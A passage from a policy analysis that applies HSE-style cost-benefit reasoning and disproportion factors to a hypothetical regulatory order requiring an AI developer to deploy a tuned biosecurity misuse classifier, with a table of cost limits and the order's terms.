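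But the 1.0 percent estimate has a 90 percent range of 0.15 to 13 percent. It also covers AI systems in general, and one developer's classifier would prevent only part of that harm because attackers could switch to another company's model.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent. That drop of 0.85 percentage points is about 14 times the 0.06 points in this case, but it comes from two measures that would apply across whole industries, so 0.06 points for one developer's classifier is not obviously too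 low.

The $100 billion figure looks more doubtful. Righetti's figures imply a value of about $8 million per death, which would put 100,000 deaths at more than $800 billion. HSE's checklist uses a 2003 value of £1.3 million per death, which gives about £134 billion. The regulator has to choose a value per death before it can calculate any benefit, and this choice alone could change the result.

The disproportion factor is also debatable. HSE's rule of thumb is 3 for workers, but an epidemic would mostly harm the public, for whom the factor could be 2 or 10. The table shows the limit for each combination, and which version the developer must adopt when the specialists' losses are included ($125 million for the tuned version, $210 million for the untuned one).

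| Yearly benefit | Factor of 2 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $40 million: neither | $60 million: neither | $200 million: tuned only |
| $60 million | $120 million: neither | $180 million: tuned only | $600 million: either |
| $180 million | $360 million: either | $540 million: either | $1.8 billion: either |

With a benefit of $60 million and a factor of 10, the regulator wouldn't have needed to correct the claim, because $437 million is already below the limit. With a factor of 2, the tuned version exceeds the limit by $5 million, far less than the uncertainty in any of the inputs. HSE's guidance for major hazards favours acting in such cases. HSE expects firms to adopt measures that seem reasonable at first sight when uncertainty is large or the worst outcome would be very serious.

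### The order

The regulator keeps to the factor of 3 and decides to require the tuned classifier, which doesn't exist yet. It could make the developer switch on the untuned one in the meantime. Over three months that would cost about $52 million, against a limit of $45 million for the same period. The regulator therefore allows three months for tuning, though a slightly higher estimate of the risk would justify acting at once. On 1 March it issues an order with these terms:

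1. From 15 March, the developer runs the classifier in the background and reports each month how many harmless requests it would have diverted, with separate figures for professional biology.
2. By 1 June, the classifier is live, with a fallback. It must stop an agreed share of test attacks and wrongly divert no more than 0.6 percent of sessions, which is the original 4 percent reduced by 85 percent.
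3. By the same date, professional biologists can apply for access with looser safeguards, and the developer answers each application within ten working days.
4. If the tuned classifier isn't ready on 1 June, the developer switches on the untuned one until it is.
5. On 1 December, the regulator compares the measured costs with the predicted $125 million and reviews the order.

The fourth term gives the developer a reason to tune quickly. The untuned version costs $210 million, which is 17 percent over the limit. The developer could object on that basis, but HSE would not find such a small excess compelling when the inputs are this uncertain.

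The deadline matters because an order that takes effect immediately can force a firm to use a cruder measure than the regulator wanted. The June export controls on Fable 5 barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to block everyone because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time.

The third term is there because the specialists' losses make up most of the remaining cost. If the access programme restored half of their lost work, the yearly total would fall from $125 million to $75 million. The regulator would have to check that the programme didn't also let attackers in.

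At the December review, the developer can ask for looser terms if it has measured costs above $180 million. The regulator can tighten the terms if a better classifier has become available, since HSE expects firms to keep reviewing their safety measures as technology advances. The regulator should also re-estimate the benefit. By then the developer will have six months of records on attempted misuse, which may show how often people try to get dangerous help, but not how many of them could have carried out an attack.
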